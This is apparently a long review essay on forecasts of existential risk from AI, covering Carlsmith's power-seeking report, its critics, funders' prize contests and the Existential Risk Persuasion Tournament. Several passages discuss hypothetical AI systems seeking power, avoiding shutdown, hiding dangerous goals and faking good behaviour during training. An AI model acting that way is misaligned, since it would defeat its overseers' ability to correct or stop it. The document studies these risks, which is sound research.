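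When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. These figures can differ because the product of the medians isn't always the median of each person's product. For example, if Anna gives two premises 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Carla gives both 20%, their products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is only 4%. When people doubt different premises, multiplying the medians can combine everyone's doubts into an estimate that few of them share. With other numbers, the product of the medians can instead be higher than the median product.

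Some superforecasters may also have given an overall figure that differed from the product of their own answers, because they distrusted the multiplication or never did it. Either way, their direct answer of 1% is a better guide to what the group believed, and it is about a fifth of Carlsmith's original estimate. The 25-fold gap in the table helps locate the disagreement but exaggerates its size.

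Their other answers show how rough such numbers are. They gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 but AGI only 40%. Carlsmith points out that the definitions differ, so both figures can be right, but he isn't sure the difference is big enough to explain the gap. If AGI did arrive by 2070, they thought there was a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

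### The multiple-stage objection

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thought Carlsmith's format had influenced his estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he accused it of the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged tendency to underestimate an event's probability by splitting the event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Six such steps give 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Soares suspected it was no coincidence that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

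The mathematics of conditional probability is sound, so the fallacy has to lie in how people estimate the probabilities. Suppose a disaster requires three failures. In half of all possible futures, people are careless and each failure has a 90% chance. In the other half, people are careful and each failure has a 10% chance. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and a forecaster who forgets to revise her view of the world at each step multiplies three 50% chances to get 12.5%. But after one failure, the future is probably a careless one, so the second failure has an 82% chance, and after two failures the third has an 89% chance. The correct total is 36.5%, about three times as high.

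Soares also objected that Carlsmith listed conditions for catastrophe, six in all, rather than conditions for survival. One could instead argue that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions weren't met, so the argument needs another premise saying that all three are necessary, and he wouldn't put the probability of that near 100%.

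Lifland, a forecaster, made the related complaint that the premises encourage readers to picture one AI system, or one group of them, and ask how likely it is to take over. But safety requires that no developer releases a system that takes over. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 64%. Lifland therefore thought that very high probabilities might be right for some premises, even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need to reach a state where nobody deploys such a system. But he thought Lifland's wider proposal, to estimate the chance of reaching a good future, would bring in too much else, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

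Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, was suspicious of the conclusion itself. A 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, and he wondered what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith's method to give a high number. Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. People should doubt Bob's next prediction, and their reasoning isn't flawed even if that prediction turns out to be right. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added that most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen. Anyone who expects this one is relying on a particular argument, and has to ask how likely each part of it is to be right.

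Carlsmith's main defence is that some claims do have many parts. For example, if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He wrote that an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and that the skill is in splitting it into that many parts. If one hidden cause connects several steps, it should become its own premise. Putting everything into a single premise, on the other hand, can hide how much has to go wrong. Gregory Lewis, who commented on the draft, said that good forecasters often break questions up like this because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen.

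The reviews suggest that the six-step format matters less than Soares feared. He tried the argument in both forms and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. That difference is small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith, since both figures are more than 13 times Carlsmith's total. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, though he gave 65% overall. Lifland shared the worry about the format but still reached 30% using it. The format would badly mislead someone who refused to go above 80% on any premise, because six probabilities of 80% multiply to 26%, but Carlsmith gave his last premise 95%. His total is low because he gave 40% to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and a critic who wants to raise it has to show that one of those estimates is wrong.

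Soares's argument about disempowerment was that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so a world where the fourth premise came true would usually be lost already. He also expected people to ignore any warning they got. His example was COVID-19, a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. His prediction of whether governments would respond by ending research that makes viruses more dangerous was "lol no". Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but countered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that led to strong reactions against nuclear power. He added that he had been thinking about raising his estimate for disempowerment, because the fourth and fifth premises might be more correlated than he had assumed. This is the best evidence that he had made the mistake Soares described, at least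 on one premise.

### How far Carlsmith moved

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying, without giving reasons, that his estimate had risen above 10%. His exchange with Soares suggests that one reason may be a higher probability of disempowerment. Raising that probability from 40% to 80%, the figure Lifland gave, would alone bring the product to 10.3%. Carlsmith has also said he came to give less weight to his gut feeling, which was more skeptical about doom than his reasoning. Neither remark shows that the reviews caused the increase. The public listing of Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews can't have prompted it, because Carlsmith added them to the list in October 2022 and July 2023.

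By the time the superforecasters reported 1%, Carlsmith's own estimate was more than ten times higher. He wrote that he had moved only somewhat toward theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for some disagreement, because he knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He was even less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on the last premise, where their median was 40%, because whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

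Carlsmith still felt obliged to become a little less worried. Higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, so lower ones had to make him less so, by the same rule that made the estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's crux example average out. The size of the change depended on how much the result surprised him, and he thought he would have expected lower numbers.

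Carlsmith's weakest reason for still disagreeing with the superforecasters is that the written arguments did not persuade him. He suggests that good forecasters' biggest advantage may be how they weigh considerations, which is hard to put into writing. If so, a reader who finds nothing new in the reviews has learned little about whether the numbers are right. His doubt about long-range questions is a stronger reason, since nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers. He also compares himself to experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, another forecasting project, who kept disagreeing with superforecasters after arguing with them.

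### What happened to the objections

The reviews led to few visible changes in the report. The June 2022 version keeps all six original probabilities and the 5% total, with notes about the higher estimate. Its warning about the multiple-stage fallacy and its appendix of shorter versions of the argument were already in the spring 2021 draft. Soares guessed that comments he and his colleagues had made on an even earlier draft prompted the appendix. Carlsmith told Bensinger that he might move the range of his estimates from a footnote into the main text, but it is still in a footnote.

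The multiple-stage objection did change the next review. Good Judgment's survey for the superforecasters included a new question about whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different probability of catastrophe from estimating it directly, and in which direction. This was a good way to follow up a criticism of method, because it let the forecasters check themselves for the alleged bias.

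Later researchers have reused Carlsmith's structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix that matches its own claims to his premises. Carlsmith's shorter version of the report, published in 2025 in a book that Thorstad co-edited, still has six premises.

Thorstad's own objection grew the most. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for instrumental convergence conflates claims of very different strength. Power would help many agents reach their goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad writes that he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many kinds of AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

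He then examines theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues showing that, in a certain mathematical sense, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. A system that is shut down has no options left, so most of these assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the system can enter but never leave. Dreamland has many options, so by the same theorems most systems should tend to go there. Either designers have an easy way to make AI harmless, or counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what a real, trained system will do.

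This is a serious objection to treating those theorems as proof that AI will seek power. It gives much less support to the 0.1% that Thorstad assigned to alignment difficulty in his review, because showing that an argument is incomplete doesn't show that its conclusion is nearly impossible. Carlsmith's defenders can also reply that his fourth premise requires only some deployed systems to seek power, not a wide range of intelligent agents. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give everyone tumours for research. But he concedes elsewhere in the paper that a system with dangerous goals would have good reason to hide them, so what a model says when asked is weak evidence about what it would do.

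The timeline estimates are the easiest part of the reviews to compare with later events. AI systems have become far better at programming, mathematics and hacking, and Carlsmith's definition of an APS system mentions both engineering and hacking. Wallace's 10%, Aschenbrenner's 25% and Garfinkel's 30% therefore look too low now, though 2070 is a long way off and people may disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Setting the timeline premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise Aschenbrenner's total from 0.5% to 2%, Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.4%, and Carlsmith's original figure from 5% to 8%, so short timelines alone would not make most of the skeptics pessimists. But the estimates for the other premises might change too, since an earlier arrival leaves less time to work on alignment. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after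 2070.

More specifically, Soares predicted that AI which was really good at programming or proving theorems would be "a hair's breadth" from full AGI. Carlsmith replied that this assumed AI would automate most intellectual work almost all at once instead of gradually. AI is now good enough at both for the disagreement to be worth watching. If people still do most other intellectual work for several more years, Carlsmith will look closer to right. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, so his forecast is the next to reach its date.

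## Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI

Unlike the reviews Open Philanthropy arranged for Carlsmith's report, a contest might bring in objections that nobody at a foundation would think to ask for. In 2022 and 2023, organisations in or near effective altruism announced three contests that offered money for criticism of their views, including those on AI.

| | Criticism contest, 2022 | Future Fund prize, 2022 | Open Philanthropy contest, 2023 |
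|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is wrong with the ideas or work of effective altruism? | How likely are AGI and a catastrophe from it? | How likely is AGI by 2043, or a catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070? |
| Judges | 14 people, many from organisations in the movement | The fund, with superforecasters as a check | Anonymous Open Philanthropy staff |
| Main criterion | Changing a judge's mind about something important | Moving the fund's stated probabilities | Changing judges' beliefs (67%) and clarifying concepts (33%) |
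| Result | 341 entries, 31 prizes, $120,000 | FTX collapsed before the deadline | 135 entries, six prizes, $225,000 |

*Announcing a contest* offered an extra $100,000 for an entry to the criticism contest that was likely to change the movement's course very significantly. Nobody won it. Two of the ten largest prizes went to work on AI.

Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing a well-known report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. To forecast when AI would transform the world, Cotra had compared the computing power needed to train it with the amounts that human brains and evolution used. Lin doubted that the AI designs of 2022 would scale up to AGI. She also questioned whether evolution's computing power is a safe upper limit on what developers will need. It is a limit only if someone can specify a set of designs that is small enough to search and includes one that works, and nobody knew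 how to do that. The judges thought she had challenged the central assumptions, but complained that she gave little help to people who had to act before anyone settled them. Rapid progress since 2022 has weakened the case for her doubt about scaling, but her point about evolution still holds because it concerns what Cotra's argument proves.

Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for warning that people working on AI might wrongly convince themselves that they are in an arms race, as well-meaning people had done with nuclear weapons.

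### Paying for a change in probability

When Nick Beckstead announced the Future Fund's prize, he published his own probabilities, which he described as fair betting odds. The fund would pay $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of them to a set threshold, and $1.5 million for a larger move. In the table, the number after each threshold is the likelihood ratio an argument would need to move a consistent reader that far.

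| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and ruins humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% (2.3) or 35% (3.1) | Below 3% (5.7) or above 75% (17) |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% (2.3) or 45% (3.3) | Below 3% (8.1) or above 75% (12) |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% (3.5) | No prize |

These terms favoured skeptics. Because 15% is much closer to 3% than to 75%, someone arguing that AI was safe could win $1.5 million with evidence a third as strong as someone arguing for doom would need.

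A prize for the best essay always has a winner, so awarding it doesn't show that the winning essay was good. The Future Fund could leave its large prizes unawarded, and awarding one would have shown roughly how much the fund had changed its views. Beckstead wrote that the reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes.

The drawback of thresholds is that they don't reward good arguments about anything else. Belfield's warning would not have moved any of the three probabilities much, even if it had changed what the fund did. Beckstead said he wanted to know if the fund should focus on different aspects of the AI problem, but a commenter pointed out that none of the prizes seemed to cover such an argument. The commenter suggested that it should be easier to convince the fund that solving alignment would cost a tenth as much than to move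 15% to 1.5%, and that it would matter as much for the fund's grants. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could judge "relatively cleanly". Smaller prizes partly made up for this, including $200,000 for a new standard reference that didn't change the probabilities.

The fund would also have been judging whether its own grants were a mistake. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars in the area, so superforecasters would read some entries independently and could recommend prizes for people the fund had wrongly passed over.

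Another commenter worried that critics, who didn't know exactly why Beckstead put the probability at 15%, might attack arguments he didn't rely on, and that the fund might then conclude that even offering $1.5 million had not turned up a flaw. The fund also said that it would not read everything or explain its decisions, so an unpaid prize could have meant that nobody had read the argument that deserved to win. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a month before the deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the fund would probably never pay the prizes.

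Open Philanthropy then announced a smaller contest, partly so that people's work on their entries would not be wasted. Six entries would win prizes, however little they changed the judges' minds (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The judges' probability estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

The winners listed in Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lean heavily toward skeptics. The two first prizes, $50,000 each, went to an essay on interest rates and Quintin Pope's essay on evolution. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI is less than 1% likely to fake good behaviour by default, and Zach Freitas-Groff won the same for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from the record of broadly similar events. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained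 to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates won the same for work on how to combine forecasts. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting tournament.

### Interest rates and the arrival of AI

The interest-rate essay, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, uses a standard formula from economics, r = ρ + σg. Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth rate of the economy. ρ is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they will not be alive to see it, and σ is how much they want to spread their spending evenly over time. The argument has four steps:

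1. If people expect AI to make them rich, g rises. They see less reason to save, so borrowers must pay more. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, moving from 2% growth to 30% growth takes the real rate from 3% to 31%.
2. If people expect AI to kill them, ρ rises. They also see less reason to save, and the rate rises again.
3. Rates were low. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and had been below zero in March.
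4. So either AI that transforms the economy is probably decades away, or investors are making an enormous mistake, worth perhaps $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone.

Chow and colleagues supported the link between real interest rates and growth by showing that, in four rich countries, higher rates tended to come before faster growth. They had no direct evidence about extinction, so they used evidence about individuals. For example, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

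A rough calculation suggests how much the essay should have moved the judges. It assumes AGI would make a loan worthless to the lender, who would be either dead or too rich to need the money. A 45% chance of this within 20 years should add about 3 percentage points to the yearly rate on a 20-year loan, while a 10% chance should add only about half a point. The 30-year rate rose by more than 1.6 points during 2022 alone, so half a point could easily go unnoticed. The essay was therefore a much stronger challenge to the judge at 45% than to the one at 10%, whose estimate it hardly called into question.

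Critics disputed the inference from interest rates to what investors believe about AGI. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors who expect AGI soon can't get rich by betting on it, because their winnings arrive when they are dead or no longer need money. They can spend more now, but no single investor can spend enough to move interest rates. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, added that investment firms don't pay anyone to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

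Others doubted that rates would rise at all. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Schukraft's announcement, suggested that people who expect longer lives, or who fear being left behind as others get rich, might save more, which would lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms. If AI mainly gives people wonderful new things to buy later, they may want to save for them.

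Economists have since tested how interest rates respond to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term bond yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, although the essay's reasoning implies that yields should rise when AI looks closer. In a 2025 version covering fewer releases, Andrews and Farboodi had suggested that investors might be lowering their growth expectations. Marginal Revolution quoted that version in a 2025 post with the same title, and answered the question "No". But in the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi find that yields fell mostly after releases that forecasters saw as good news for AI progress, so disappointment is a poor explanation. They now suggest that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

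In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields move one way after companies release closed models and the other way after they release open ones, which anyone can download and modify. The total effect of AI news on rates may therefore be small.

The essay is probably still right that investors in 2022 were not expecting AGI soon. Several of its critics agreed, and one, Daniel Eth, thought it so obvious that he wondered what the judges had learned. The essay's method of inferring this from low interest rates has held up less well. If good news about AI can push rates down, low rates are not much evidence that investors think AGI is far away.

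### Evolution and the averaging of forecasts

Pope's essay was about the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite human evolution, because humans became vastly more capable in a short time by evolutionary standards. Pope replied that the human leap came when people could pass large amounts of knowledge to their children. Before that, most of what an animal learned died with it. AI developers already put most of their computing power into learning itself, so he saw no similar bottleneck whose removal would cause a leap. He then considered two other ways AI might improve suddenly and argued that people could manage both.

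In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, a reader called Max H objected that human-level AI is dangerous instead because it could think about its own training and deceive people, so even a small, gradual improvement might let it outwit them. Pope answered that half of his essay dealt with sudden gains from other sources. Max H was not satisfied, because Pope had assumed that today's safety methods would keep working on an AI that understood them.

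Pope gives good reasons not to treat human evolution as a precedent for a sharp left turn, but removing that argument doesn't make one unlikely. Fast progress since 2023 doesn't settle the question, because Pope never denied that AI could improve quickly. A system whose safety training failed because its abilities had grown would be evidence against him.

Bates's entry also addressed the problem of multiplying many steps. He collected forecasts for each stage leading to an AI catastrophe, combined them, and summarised the result with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high estimates than an ordinary average does. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, depending on facts nobody knows yet. The chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, thought Bates should have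 led with the ordinary average, which was 9.7% in Bates's results.

Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean as the method with the best record for combining different people's forecasts. He thought the bigger mistake was treating the stages as independent. That assumption makes the total too low if the same forecasters are pessimistic at every stage, as with the careless and careful futures in the discussion of Carlsmith's premises. Sevilla would have calculated each person's total before combining them. His objection doesn't depend on anything AI has done since 2023, so it is as strong now as it was then.

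### Why the judges moved so little

When a commenter asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft said the staff held a range of opinions. Even for the judges, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He explained that the contest had looked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview, so the winners were unsurprisingly more skeptical than the staff.

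That explains why the winners were skeptical, but not why they had so little effect. The entries may have been weak, in which case the judges were right to keep roughly the same views. All three essays above had gaps that readers found quickly, and Schukraft wrote that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

The other possibility is that nothing would have changed the judges' minds. Their organisation had already published a large body of research on AI risk, and the rules said this work broadly represented their views. But their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of ten, so they can't all have been defending the same number. How far an argument moves a judge also depends on the judge's initial estimate. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 against catastrophe lowers an estimate of 50% to 33%, but lowers an estimate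 of 5% only to 2.6%.

The judges may also have heard the arguments before. Chow and colleagues published their essay in January 2023, two months before the contest opened, and Garfinkel had questioned the comparison with evolution in his review of Carlsmith's report. A judge who had already taken these points into account would have had little reason to change their view again, and this explanation seems at least as likely as stubbornness.

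Open Philanthropy could have helped outsiders tell these explanations apart by publishing each judge's probabilities from before and after they read the finalists. Superforecasters could also have read the same entries, as the Future Fund had planned. If the superforecasters had changed their probabilities a lot and the staff had not, that would have suggested the staff were too attached to their views.

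### Who entered and who judged

Thorstad, the most skeptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, asked Open Philanthropy to add judges from outside effective altruism. He argued that a panel of insiders would pick the arguments that insiders like, which are not always the best ones. Schukraft replied that the organisation had considered outside judges but wanted entries to change its own thinking, which outsiders would find harder to represent. But he shared some of Thorstad's worry. He expected most entries to come from people who already held Open Philanthropy's basic worldview, and he feared that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because they were unfamiliar with its style and standards of argument.

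Schukraft had a good reason to have his own staff judge the essays, since only they could say whether an essay had changed their minds. But Thorstad's objection still applies, because staff who weren't persuaded by an essay can't show that they were right to reject it.

The winners partly support the worry about who enters. Bates had also won the top prize in the 2022 contest, $25,000 for work on a charity evaluator's models, although he described himself as a relative outsider to the movement. The AI contest also drew few attacks on the skeptics. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, commented on Schukraft's announcement that he hadn't thought to enter his rebuttal and regretted this once the interest-rate essay won.

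Judges can reward criticism they disagree with. In 2022, judges gave $1,000 to Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, even though many of them rejected its claims. But in 2023, judges passed over Marius Hobbhahn's entry, which argued that Cotra's method should lead people to expect advanced AI sooner. Given how quickly AI has improved since, his entry may have been the more useful challenge on timelines.

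### Whether any grant or estimate changed

Schukraft named no grant or published estimate that changed because of the 2023 contest. Another commenter asked whether any entry had changed a judge's probabilities or identified a crux, two of the ways to win under the contest's rules, and got no answer in that discussion. Judges may still have changed their minds privately. One judge in the 2022 contest, who read 170 entries, thought that fundamental criticism has little effect when people first read it but changes what they notice over about three years. Outsiders can't check such a slow change unless the judges describe it.

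A non-AI entry in the 2022 contest had a much clearer effect. Joel McGuire and two colleagues pointed out that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had not properly accounted for the benefits of deworming children fading over time. GiveWell agreed that it should account more for this, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected $2–8 million in grants. It could estimate this amount because it had published a model linking its assumptions about deworming to its funding decisions. Open Philanthropy had published its judges' range of probabilities, but not how a change in those probabilities would affect its grants.

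## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

Open Philanthropy did not disclose how far its contest had changed each judge's views. The Forecasting Research Institute had already recorded people's forecasts before and after they argued. From June to October 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid superforecasters and subject experts to estimate the chance of various disasters, try to persuade one another, and estimate again.

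### Four rounds of forecasting

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear or climate risks or in threats to humanity generally. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next the institute merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised its own once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all.

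It is hard to pay people for accuracy when the event is human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, partly because good early indicators are hard to find. The institute therefore rewarded accuracy on short-range questions and gave prizes for good written reasoning. For dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction might predict a median of 3% for experts and 0.5% for superforecasters. She earns more the closer those two predictions are to the groups' actual medians. Her own 10% forecast does not affect what she earns, so she can report it honestly but has no financial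 incentive to make it accurate.

### The gap after the debate

Participants in the tournament forecast two outcomes. Catastrophe meant AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The EA Forum summary of the results gives the median final forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
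|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

These gaps remained after four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their forecasts. Karger says the institute collected too little data on the short-range questions to compare the start of the tournament with the end, which he calls a flaw in the project. As a result, nobody can tell whether the debate brought the groups closer on how fast AI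 would improve.

Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. For forecasts to 2100, this is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

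The superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed partly about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, which narrowed the gap between the groups from sixfold to a little over twofold.

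The groups made fairly similar forecasts of AI capabilities. Karger reports that the experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. For an AI that had written three New York Times bestsellers, the experts said 2038 and the superforecasters 2050. But the groups disagreed sharply about how such AI would affect the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

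The catastrophe and extinction figures leave out a permanent AI takeover that spares most people, which Carlsmith's estimate includes. One of the skeptics' main arguments is that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. This is a good argument against extinction, but it doesn't make losing control to AI any less likely.

The exact numbers also deserve caution. Karger says that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds rather than percentages, and gave examples of very unlikely events, their median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but nobody has shown by how much. People have relied on the tournament's numbers anyway. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence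 of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treats its forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, though he accepts that they may be wrong.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially on questions about the distant future, where no result would show them to be wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that dangerous AI is decades away, since someone with that belief should give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100. Such a belief less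 easily explains why the worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was, even though the tournament rewarded them for guessing this correctly.

Karger also notes that people's beliefs about different risks were correlated, which could mean that participants disagreed about how fragile the world is, and not only about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* similarly reports that skeptics see the world as more resilient. But the experts didn't give higher numbers for everything. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, observes that the two groups also roughly agreed about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. They disagreed about events that had no historical record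 to start from.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the format. Alexander quotes his complaint that the organisers spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to take on more. McCluskey would rather have argued about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled that everyone had already been forecasting for months when the experts and superforecasters met, and that nobody had to post in the discussions. The experts dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so they seem to have found it especially tiring or had less reason to stay.

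Overload probably reduced persuasion, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's later eight-week study focused on AI and its two groups still converged very little.

McCluskey was also disappointed by the arguments about AI. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl's work, which made the problem seem solvable. After seeing the tournament's results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI only from 33% to 20–25%. He didn't go further mainly because of McCluskey's account, since he found it hard to defer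 to people whose arguments he had already rejected.

McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, though, and Alexander judged the arguments as someone on the worried side. The teams' written summaries contain better arguments, which bear on the forecasts even if a reader finds them unconvincing. Skeptics argued that today's methods might need new breakthroughs, that people would defend themselves, and that AI could improve security as well as weaken it. Worried participants replied that an AI might have to succeed only once, and that it could have a reason to stop people from shutting it down.

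### The forecasts that came due

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. (The count of 59 presumably treats a question asked about several dates as one.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions concerned AI milestones on the following tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages of text; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

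| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's original report, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores for 2030. These findings can both be right, because two groups can expect similar scores by 2030 while one gives much more probability to reaching them early.

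The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The choice of questions favored these rules, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

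### Whether the experts have earned more trust on risk

The AI results suggest an argument for siding with the experts about catastrophe:

1. The experts gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that actually happened.
2. They did so because they understood AI better, and not through luck or a habit of expecting too much from technology.
3. People who understand how fast AI will improve are also better at judging whether it will cause a catastrophe.
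4. The experts' estimates of AI risk therefore deserve more weight than the superforecasters'.

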